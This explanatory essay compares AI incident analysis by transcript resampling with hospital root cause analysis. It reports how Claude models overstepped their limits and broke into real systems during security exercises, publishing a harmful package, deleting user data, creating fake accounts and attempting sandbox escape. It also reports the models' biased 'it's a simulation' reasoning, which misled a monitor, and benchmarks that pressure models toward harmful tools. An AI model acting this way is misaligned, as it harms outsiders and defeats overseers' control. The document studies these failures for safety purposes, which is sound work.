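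Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases for some of the models. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The unsafe share of relevant actions barely changed, from about 20% to about 18%. Supplying the screenshots therefore left the agents' judgement about the same but roughly tripled their rate of unsafe actions, mainly because more of their actions were relevant.

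Strong models can also look safe because they don't finish their tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort made only 0.2% of the dangerous bookings, but it ran out of steps in 93% of those runs. It completed 24.2% of the harmless bookings. At low effort, it made 3.6% of the dangerous bookings and completed 83.6% of the harmless ones.

Harmless requests provide the same check for tool calls. Command R 7B, one of the models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made unsafe calls for only 11% of harmful requests, compared with 54% for Qwen3-14B, but every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe. It used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, while Llama 3.1 70B used them for 83%.

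Some evaluations now give such runs their own category. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, classifies 12.5% of runs as "Incapable", meaning that the agent avoided harm by abandoning the task or refusing unnecessarily. An investigator using oracles needs at least this much detail at every step. If an oracle prevents harm in 10 runs out of 100 and enables it in another 10, the harm rate stays the same and the oracle appears to have no effect.

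### Checking that a rise reflects willingness

Giving every model the means to do harm rules out inability as an explanation more directly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools. Each task could in principle be completed with a safe tool or a harmful one, and the instructions warned against the harmful tool. The safe tool always returned an error, while messages put growing pressure on the model to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing the harmful tool reached 79.0%.

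Even when models were given the means to cause harm, their scores depended on how the tools were presented. Giving the harmful tools innocent names raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same. The score therefore measures willingness under one description of the choice, and some of the increase may come from failures to recognize the danger.

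An oracle can also make results worse without revealing any willingness to cause harm. In the captioning program that Nushi and colleagues studied, one photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the word detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the component that wrote the sentences rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and mentioned a person instead. Similarly, an agent that gains new abilities has more opportunities to make honest mistakes.

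To attribute a rise to willingness, the investigator therefore needs evidence that the model recognized the harm. In the hospital example, the investigator would next keep the manual page and add a sentence explaining that changing a referral date falsifies a medical record and can delay urgent treatment. If falsification drops from 30% back to 2%, the assistant probably had not understood what the edit meant. If it stays near 30% and the assistant's reasoning mentions the falsification, a mistake is a much less likely explanation.

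## How Anthropic analysed its models' attacks on real systems

In 2026, investigators had to work out whether AI models had understood the harm they did to real organizations. Four of Anthropic's Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security exercises. Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had noticed the error. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

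| Model | Why it left the exercise | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public software repository | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, but found a real company with nearly the same name as its target | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
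| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its token allowance |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that they had no internet access. Because of this belief, the models assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the exercise). If that was right, the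 remedy was to seal off the network and give the models accurate instructions.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this diagnosis, attributing the attacks to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. The researchers conceded that in July they had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. By then they had also found the fourth incident, which they examined less closely. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

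### Restarting a recorded run

Rerunning the exercises in their original form was unsafe because the models might have attacked real systems again, so Anthropic chose actions in the transcripts, edited what the model had seen just before them, and resampled from those points. A language model then graded whether the tested model still took the harmful action. Where the tested model continued for several turns, another Claude model simulated the results of its tool calls.

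Unlike a full rerun, this measures what a change does at one moment of a run already under way, so the choice of moment matters. Mythos 5's run, the one that worried Anthropic most, had 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet at action 30, decided to publish the package between actions 60 and 69, and published it around action 1,400, after long attempts to register an account.

### Whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system

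Mythos 5 might have attacked real systems because it could not tell them from simulated ones. To test this, the researchers showed each tool result from the run, without the preceding context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% came from a real system.

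The model could therefore read most of this evidence correctly, which counts against missing knowledge as the cause. The size of the gap between the two figures is harder to interpret. One figure comes from answers to a direct question and the other from a grader's reading of unprompted reasoning. The copies also had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, and even a careful person given that assurance would need more evidence to conclude that a result was real. Builders of security exercises also try to make them look real, so the copies might have called many simulated results real. A stricter test would give the copies the original prompt, without the model's later reasoning, and mix in results from an exercise that really was sealed.

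Passages from the run itself are more informative. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that the repository's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next reasoning step, it recognized that publishing the package on the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it decided this because it did not recognize the certificates securing its connections and because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. So before the model went ahead, it had considered that the repository might be real and knew that publishing the package would then be wrong.

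The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, although nothing it had found since made a simulation more likely. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that Mythos 5 knowingly risked harm, and thinks it became more convinced that it was in a simulation as it went on.

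But some of this change had other causes. The rate fell to near zero after the software first compacted the context into a summary and jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction, so the answers depended partly on what each summary contained. They also depended on the audience, since the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

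### Evidence that changed the model's words but not its actions

If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. The researchers restarted the run at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added signs of a real system to what it had seen, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation instead also made no clear difference to its actions. In replays from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, it acted outside the exercise 74% to 89% of the time, whichever evidence it saw.

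On these figures, the share attributed to evidence that the target was real is about zero. But the evidence may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. When the researchers then asked about consequences, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in 17% of replays with the added signs of reality and 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real repository or "a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless".

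The next change was a step of successive elimination, because the researchers kept the earlier edits and added one line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Harm would fall gradually as the evidence got stronger if the model were simply ignorant, and would not fall at all if it were completely indifferent. Mythos 5's behaviour instead stayed the same while the evidence left room for doubt and changed when the doubt was gone. This is what one would expect from a model that will not attack a system it has to admit is real, but resolves every doubt in favour of continuing. The inserted line may also have acted as a warning, since ordinary tool results seldom state that a host is not a replica.

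### A reminder that lost its force

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its harmful actions largely because it had already begun them. To test this, the researchers restarted the run near those actions and inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came last in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn followed the message, 45% when two did, and 40% when three did. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 run and the internal research model's run.

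The experiment suggests that a model's own recent activity can outweigh a rule that is in the context, only three turns back. The result is not evidence that the model had lost an instruction, because the original prompt contained no limits on scope and the message supplied something new.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. If the later turns came from the recorded run, they make it look as if the model read the reminder and continued the attack. A model that had received the reminder at that point would have done this only about one time in ten. In that case, the 40% was measured on a model whose record suggests it had already decided to ignore the rule. Using neutral turns of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to distance alone.

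### Two models that went wrong for other reasons

Claude Opus 4.7 did similar harm for a different reason. Its reasoning plainly described a real website with real users. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had authorization. It usually supposed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise. The researchers restarted its run with several additions and measured how often it acted against the company's site:

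| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to get past its controls | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, while further proof that the company was real made little, as expected given that Opus 4.7 already accepted this. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, which would give the 46-point drop caused by the notice a margin of error of about 18 points. The effect of permission is therefore clear, but the business record could have had a moderate effect that so few replays would miss.

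Like the list of penicillins, the notice may have worked partly as an instruction. The recklessness was in never checking who owned the site or whether the model had permission. In replays of the key moments, Opus 4.7 raised either question only 1.5% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

After its target shut down, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model judged 31% that way in its own reasoning. This gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, and the evidence was more mixed. When questioned, the model always admitted at least some bias. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of this period, so the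 error was not specific to one run.

However, its decision to stop may have been due to chance. The July account described it as the only model that recognized a real target and withdrew, and suggested this might be a sign that more advanced models behave better. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model withdrew in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of withdrawing in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94%. But if a model that decides to continue once tends to do so again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

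This withdrawal did depend on whether the model believed the situation was real. Replacing the real company's name with an invented one reduced the withdrawal rate to 0%, and starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%.

The researchers also tried telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the exercise had made it impossible to complete. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and within ten turns in 40% of replays that started during its deliberation about the internet. The lack of an accepted way to stop was therefore a major cause of this attack. It probably also contributed to the Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model tried to abandon the exercise eight times.

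### Bias without a hidden plan

These experiments explain why Anthropic no longer attributes the attacks to a false belief alone. Mythos 5 could identify signs of a real system and what they implied, but it hardly changed its behaviour when it saw more of them. Its error also consistently favoured finishing the exercise. This behaviour falls between a mistake and misalignment, because the model seems to have avoided a conclusion that would have required it to stop.

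Attributing the attacks to a secret long-term goal would require different evidence. Anthropic found that all the models kept working on their assigned exercise, and it found no cooperation with other agents and no attempt to conceal the models' actions. The lack of concealment is weak evidence against a secret goal, as it was for Kimi K2 Thinking, but a goal beyond the exercise would not help explain anything in the runs either.

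The researchers also could not establish that Mythos 5 was lying about its beliefs. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words produced a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. But the output of such tools can be false, and some of it has an innocent explanation. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate summary of the text the model was writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak support.

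The researchers also built new situations to look for a lasting tendency towards recklessness. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also tried to break out of its restricted environment in about 59% of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks, so the recklessness was not confined to security work. Earlier misbehaviour in the transcript cannot explain these results, because the runs began from scratch. But in every severely harmful run of the simulated exercise, the model believed, this time correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

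Anthropic states several other limits. Edited transcripts and invented tool results cannot fully reproduce the original exercises, and may cause unusual behaviour. Resampling leaves the model's earlier actions in place, so it may partly measure the model's tendency to continue harm already begun. Language models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. The researchers therefore trust comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single rate. By that standard, the comparison of replays with and without realism cues is better evidence than the 79% figure, because the same grader judged both sets.

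### A second incident and a partly independent test

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, where it had internet access by design. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

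Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined this run for AISI. They designed their own experiment but shared findings with Anthropic, so the two investigations are not fully independent. They edited the summary the model received after compaction, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four of these, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

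The position of the text may explain the apparent conflict between this result and Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original attack. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result and let the model continue briefly, whereas the clarifications were in a summary that the model had to keep following for up to 50 turns. The fading effect of the reminders suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

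Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5, for example, cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

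Motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but the maintainer was human, so nearly any argument that led to the wrong answer had to point towards a simulation. A better test would be a task that Mythos 5 could finish only by treating a simulated person as real. Motivated reasoning should then lead it to argue that the person is real, whereas a mere habit of assuming simulations should not.

### The search for a cause in training

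Anthropic suggested this habit while looking for the origin of the bias. Models spend much of their training in simulated environments, so they may default to assuming a simulation when it is unclear whether a situation is real. In some computer-use tasks with simulated websites, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real more often than most other recent models. But the rate fell during training, from about 0.65% of episodes to 0.14%. Milder kinds of biased reasoning also fell, from 3.4% to 2.0%. If training had consistently rewarded the bias, these rates should have risen.

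The researchers also scored models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The two newest models averaged about 1.6 and 1.7. Mythos 5, which had the worst incident, averaged about 4, still better than most older models, which averaged 4.5 to 5.9. Either the test doesn't measure something important about the incident, or the older models were just as biased but had less skill or opportunity to do damage.

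The best evidence comes from a training experiment. The researchers started from the same half-trained version of Mythos 5, which averaged about 5.2, and added more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Leaving them out probably left Mythos 5 more biased than it needed to be, but it can't have created the bias, which was already stronger in the half-trained version. Anthropic concludes that it found no single root cause.

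Newer models behave better in these tests. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may explain the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of it would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

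### Outside review and criticism

Anthropic was investigating its own product, and its first conclusion had been the one more favorable to the company. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts, staff and confidential information. A separate METR review from October was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written, and the company had the right to veto publication. The review does not verify the resampling experiments.

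Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, looks for the cause outside the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin objects that people have lumped together incidents with different origins, and argues that they all lacked monitoring. Anthropic accepts much of this, since it believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed as intended. The operational and alignment explanations are compatible, because the harm needed both an open connection and a model that would misuse it.

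Monitoring would have helped only if the model's reasoning could not easily mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can halt a run in progress caught the behaviour reliably.

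## How hospitals classify root causes, and how that compares with elimination

Restarting a model from a recorded transcript can't measure the causes that Ciaran Martin stressed, such as missing monitoring, because they arise from decisions people made before the run began. Hospitals look for such causes with root cause analysis, in which a team works backwards from the record of an incident. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 healthcare organizations and programmes, has required this analysis for serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*.

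### From the record to a category

The team begins by collecting evidence. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists hospital records, interviews, written statements and staff rotas as typical sources, and notes that some are much more reliable than others. The team then puts the events in order. In *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, researchers drew a diagram of each case that combined written records with interviews. In one case, a relative had noticed swelling and dark urine before a resident's heart attack.

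Next, the team asks why each event happened, and then why that cause arose, which produces a branching diagram called a causal tree. The causes at the ends of the branches are the root causes. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, gives the example of a patient who receives another patient's medicine. On one branch, nobody checked the patient's wristband because a badly designed printer had jammed and left the patient without one. On another, two patients with similar names shared a room because a norovirus outbreak had left the ward with too few nurses to rearrange the beds.

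The team has to stop looking for deeper causes at some point, since it could go on to ask why a company designed a bad printer. In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009) used the PRISMA method and ended each branch when they had no more objective information. They left out staff members' guesses about deeper causes.

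The last step is to give each root cause a category. PRISMA uses the Eindhoven Classification Model, which has 20 categories in five groups. Nine cover human error, such as failing to apply knowledge to an unfamiliar problem, omitting a check or making a simple slip. The technical, organizational and human groups each have an "external" category for causes that the investigating organization or department can't control.

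### What ten emergency departments found

Smits and colleagues asked staff at ten Dutch emergency departments to report anything unintended that harmed a patient or could have done so. Each department took part for 8 to 14 weeks between October 2006 and December 2007. A researcher interviewed the person behind each report, usually within a few days, and then built a causal tree of the event. The researchers identified 845 root causes across the 522 reported events, half of which had only one.

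| Group | What it covers | Root causes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Mistakes in knowledge, checking, coordination, carrying out tasks and monitoring, and slips | 510 | 60% |
| Organizational | Protocols, passing on knowledge, management priorities, safety culture | 211 | 25% |
| Technical | Design, construction and materials of equipment, software and forms | 91 | 11% |
| Patient-related | Characteristics of the patient that staff can't control | 20 | 2% |
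| Other | Anything that fits no other category | 13 | 2% |

The share of human causes is high partly because of where the trees ended. About half of the human causes, 260 of 510, arose outside the emergency department, and the researcher interviewed nobody outside it. In one case, a surgeon went into the operating theatre and forgot to pass the pager to a colleague. An interview might have revealed that the hospital had no procedure for handing over pagers, which would have added an organizational cause. Staff may also have found it easier to report other people's mistakes than their own, because the reports were not anonymous.

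Another rule excluded missing safeguards from the count. An automatic alert would have prevented two staff members from ordering the same blood test, but the department had no such alert, so Smits and colleagues did not list its absence as a cause. An elimination test that added the alert would count every duplicate the alert prevented. The 60% therefore describes the causes that PRISMA's rules recognize, and does not mean that better staff performance would prevent 60% of the events.

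### The WHO's classification of incidents

The World Health Organization developed its International Classification for Patient Safety so that hospitals and countries could compare their incident reports. One part of it sorts incidents into 13 types, such as medication, documentation, medical equipment, patient accidents and clinical procedures. These types describe what went wrong without identifying the cause.

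*A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) applied the 13 types to 1,015 reports from one Dutch hospital, with up to three types per report. The results depended heavily on where the reports came from. Problems with diagnosis made up 0.8% of the classifications in staff reports, 9.7% in patients' complaints and 16% in reviews of the records of patients who had died. Rude or inappropriate behaviour made up 0.3% in staff reports and 22.2% in complaints.

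A company that learned of its AI's failures only through user complaints would have the same problem. It would hear about rude answers, but seldom about errors that users could not recognize.

### Criticisms and replies

Peerally and colleagues first criticize the method's name, which implies that an incident has a single root cause. Card finds this fault most clearly in "five whys", a popular shortcut that follows one chain of causes through five questions. In the case of the wrong medicine, three teams could all reason correctly, yet one could end at the printer's design, another at the hospital's purchasing process and a third at a culture of rushing. The full causal tree for that case contained more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a single chain would give the hospital less than 3% of the possible targets.

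This criticism applies more to the shortcut than to causal trees, which Card recommends as an alternative. But a tree doesn't guarantee a broad analysis, since many of the Dutch events had only one root cause.

Card also rejects the assumption that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. A device that prevents nurses from giving medicine without scanning a wristband would stop this error even if the printer and the purchasing process stayed the same. A better safety culture would be harder to achieve but would prevent many other errors too. The choice between adding an automatic allergy check to the hospital assistant and retraining it not to hurry is similar.

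Hindsight can also mislead investigators. Once they know that a patient received the wrong medicine, the missing wristband looks like an obvious warning, though it may have been one of many small problems that night. English hospitals use a review tool that gives investigation reports a higher mark for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, such as "if the nurse had checked, this would not have happened". Such a statement identifies a missed check but doesn't explain the nurse's actions.

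Successive elimination is entirely counterfactual reasoning, but the investigator tests each counterfactual by running it. Hindsight can still influence which oracles the investigator tries. Someone who knows about the allergic reaction will restate the allergy, and probably won't think to restate the patient's kidney function or weight. Restating one of those facts instead would also serve as a control for the allergy reminder.

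### Why investigations often end with a person

Root cause analysis is supposed to look beyond individual mistakes, but investigators often don't. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. They extracted 923 contributing factors, circumstances that made an incident more likely, and assigned each to one or more levels of the health system. Of the 1,458 classifications, 47% were at the level of people and 19% at the level of the organization. In 32 investigations, the only factors were at the level of people, although almost all 300 teams described their approach as systems-based.

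The 47% overstates how often investigators blamed individuals, because the level of people also includes team communication and the patient's condition. Factors specific to staff, such as their decisions, made up 17%. The small number of factors per investigation is a clearer sign of shallow analysis. Investigators found a median of two, and found none in 23% of investigations, whereas specialists in human factors (the study of how people interact with their work and tools) typically find 15 or 16 in an aviation incident.

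Whether a root cause counts as human or system can also depend on one grouping decision. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) classified 504 root causes from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals as 49% system causes, 46% staff behaviour and 4% patient factors. The staff group included 152 cases in which someone had not followed a policy or guideline. The British classification they used puts these cases under "task", which they otherwise counted as a system factor. If they had kept the cases under "task", system causes would have made up about 80% of the total and staff behaviour 16%.

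Kwok and colleagues also doubted many of these labels. Safety researchers use "violation" to mean a deliberate departure from a rule, but many of the investigations applied it to staff who had forgotten a step or not noticed a problem. Investigators also need to be careful with the label when an AI model doesn't follow an instruction, since the model may have lost track of the instruction.

### Weak recommendations

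Investigators' recommendations tend to be weak. Both studies rated them on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Weak recommendations, such as training, depend on people changing their behaviour, while strong ones change equipment or processes to make the error difficult or impossible.

| | Hong Kong | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2% | 6% |
| Medium | 15% | 51% |
| Weak | 82% | 43% |

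Training and education alone made up 61% of the recommendations in Hong Kong. The scale rates measures by how well they are expected to work, but neither study measured whether harm later fell. Kwok and colleagues also point out that the scale counts a proposal for further study as weak, even if that study later leads to a strong measure.

Peerally and colleagues describe a case that shows why such remedies can fail. A surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye after an assistant and the surgeon had each brought one into the operating room. The hospital responded with training, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens.

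Investigators may diagnose a cause correctly and still make a weak recommendation if they recommend what they have the power to change. Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic records system, and Kwok and colleagues explain that any change to it must pass several committees and technical tests, which usually takes months or even years. A department can organize a training session much sooner.

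Several of the Hong Kong incidents closely resemble the allergy example. Staff had prescribed and given patients drugs to which they had known allergies. The allergy was in free text, so the electronic system could not compare it with the prescription and gave no warning. Some investigation teams recommended training staff to check allergies, while others recommended converting the free text into entries the system could read. Because each team investigated its own incident, nobody had to reconcile the two recommendations. Kwok and colleagues therefore recommend analysing similar incidents together, as do Peerally and colleagues.

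### England's move away from root causes

England has gone further and replaced its old approach with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). The framework began in August 2022 and became mandatory for hospital trusts in autumn 2023, according to Couto and Welch's *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (2026). NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) says that the designers of root cause analysis meant it to cover whole systems, but that in practice it encouraged simple chains of cause and effect.

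Under the new framework, investigators look for several contributing factors that interact, instead of a root cause. They consider six parts of a work system: people, tasks, tools and technology, the immediate environment, the organization, and the world outside it. Hospitals also have more freedom not to investigate. If they already understand a type of incident well, NHS England advises them to work on improvements instead.

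Early evidence on the effects of the change is mixed. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health trust. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for involving patients, families and staff rose from 0.86 to 2, and the average for using a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2. The newer reports contained more than twice as many recommendations, but most in both groups belonged to the least effective category.

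Fourteen reports from one trust are too few to settle much. The higher scores are also open to doubt because Challinor and colleagues used the review tool mentioned above, which some staff use as a checklist when they write their reports, according to *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* by HSSIB, England's national body for investigating patient safety. HSSIB found that staff welcomed the move away from blame but often lacked the time and training to use the new methods. Beginners tended to sort factors into the six parts as if into separate "buckets", and so missed the interactions the framework was supposed to reveal.

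### The allergy case classified both ways

Suppose the doctor in the allergy example followed the assistant's advice during a busy night shift, and the patient had a severe reaction. The WHO's classification treats this as a medication incident, whatever the reason for the recommendation. A causal tree for the incident could have at least six end points. The table compares these with what successive elimination can measure. The percentage points in the last column come from the first order of elimination, in which the unchanged conversation had a harm rate of 40%.

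| End point of the tree | Eindhoven category | What elimination can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant did not connect the drug with penicillin | Technical, external | 15 points when the investigator supplies the drug class |
| The software did not keep the allergy close to the request | Technical, design | 15 points when the investigator restates the allergy |
| The developers rewarded quick answers | Organizational, external | 6 points when the investigator puts safety first, though this does not prove the cause |
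| The doctor did not check the chart | Human, verification | Nothing, unless doctors take part in the runs |
| One doctor was covering two wards | Organizational, management priorities | Nothing |
| The pharmacy program could not read an allergy entered as free text | Technical, design | The effect of a readable entry, by testing the pharmacy program |

The record doesn't distinguish between the first three rows, so a hospital team following PRISMA's rule against guessing would have to end this branch at "the assistant recommended a penicillin" and classify that as an external technical failure. Elimination can extend this branch, but it can't supply the others, because rerunning the conversation produces only another recommendation, with no doctor, ward or pharmacy to act on it.

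Categories written for hospital staff also fit a model awkwardly. If the team treated the assistant as a member of staff, its failure to take the allergy into account could count as an omitted check. No human category covers a lasting preference for speed over safety. The closest match is "management priorities", which covers decisions that put production ahead of safety. Choosing that category would direct the team's attention to the people who designed the assistant's training.

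### Reruns, overlapping causes and missing checks

A hospital team can't rerun an incident to see whether it was bad luck, so it may end up finding a cause for something that happened by chance. It can test a suspected cause by changing it and counting later incidents, but this takes time, and other conditions change meanwhile.

Card describes a test of this kind outside medicine. Swarms of midges, dazzled by the lights at sunset, were dirtying the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the number of midges by about 85%, which strongly supported the diagnosis. The remedy still failed, because tourists photographing the monuments complained until the lights went back to their earlier time. An oracle that removes most of the harm from an AI system can be just as impractical.

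Both methods allow one incident to have several causes, but their percentages mean different things. In the Dutch study, an event with three root causes added three to the total, and each root cause received one category, so the shares add up to 100%. The shares show how often each kind of cause appeared, but they don't predict how many incidents a remedy would prevent. Elimination measures prevention directly, though when an incident has joint causes, the order in which the investigator applies the oracles affects how much of the prevention is attributed to each cause.

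Organizational causes can disappear from an elimination analysis if the investigator tests only the model. Suppose the assistant recommends a penicillin in 40% of runs and the doctor accepts half of these recommendations. The patient then receives a penicillin in 20% of cases. Supplying all three oracles lowers the assistant's rate to 4% and the patient's to 2%. A working pharmacy check that catches 90% of such prescriptions also lowers the patient's rate to 2%, even if the assistant doesn't change at all:

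0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.02

A team that tested only the assistant would attribute 18 of the 20 points to the assistant's errors, while a team that tested only the pharmacy check would attribute the same 18 points to the missing check. Both would be right about what their own remedy achieves. An investigator can include deployment choices, such as whether to have a pharmacy check, by measuring harm to the patient instead of harmful recommendations and treating the check as one more oracle.

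Staffing is harder to include. A hospital could ask doctors to respond to the assistant's recommendations in a simulation, some of them under time pressure, but they might behave differently on a real night shift. Interviews are a more practical way to find out that one doctor was covering two wards.

### What the two methods cost and which remedies they suggest

Root cause analysis takes skilled staff a lot of time. Under England's old framework, a team had 60 working days to complete a full report on a serious incident, and US hospitals have 45 days, according to Peerally and colleagues. The Australian reports averaged more than 21 pages. HSSIB heard of staff who completed investigations in their own time because their employers had not set aside any work time for them.

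In elimination, running the model often costs less than grading its answers. If a medical expert took two minutes to grade each of the 4,000 answers in the allergy example, the grading would take about 133 hours and cost about $5,300 at $40 an hour, the rate in the study of medical calculations below. An automatic grader would reduce this cost, but an expert would still need to check a sample of its decisions. The hospital also has to pay someone to prepare accurate oracles, and it needs access to the same version of the model.

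The two methods also lead to different remedies. A category such as "omitted check" suggests a general response, which explains why so many investigations end in training. In elimination, an oracle is often a prototype of the remedy. The allergy reminder, for example, is a prototype of a permanent allergy list. But elimination can test only the remedies that someone has thought of. A hospital could therefore start by interviewing the doctor, the pharmacist and the software supplier and building a causal tree, then use it to decide which changes are worth testing.

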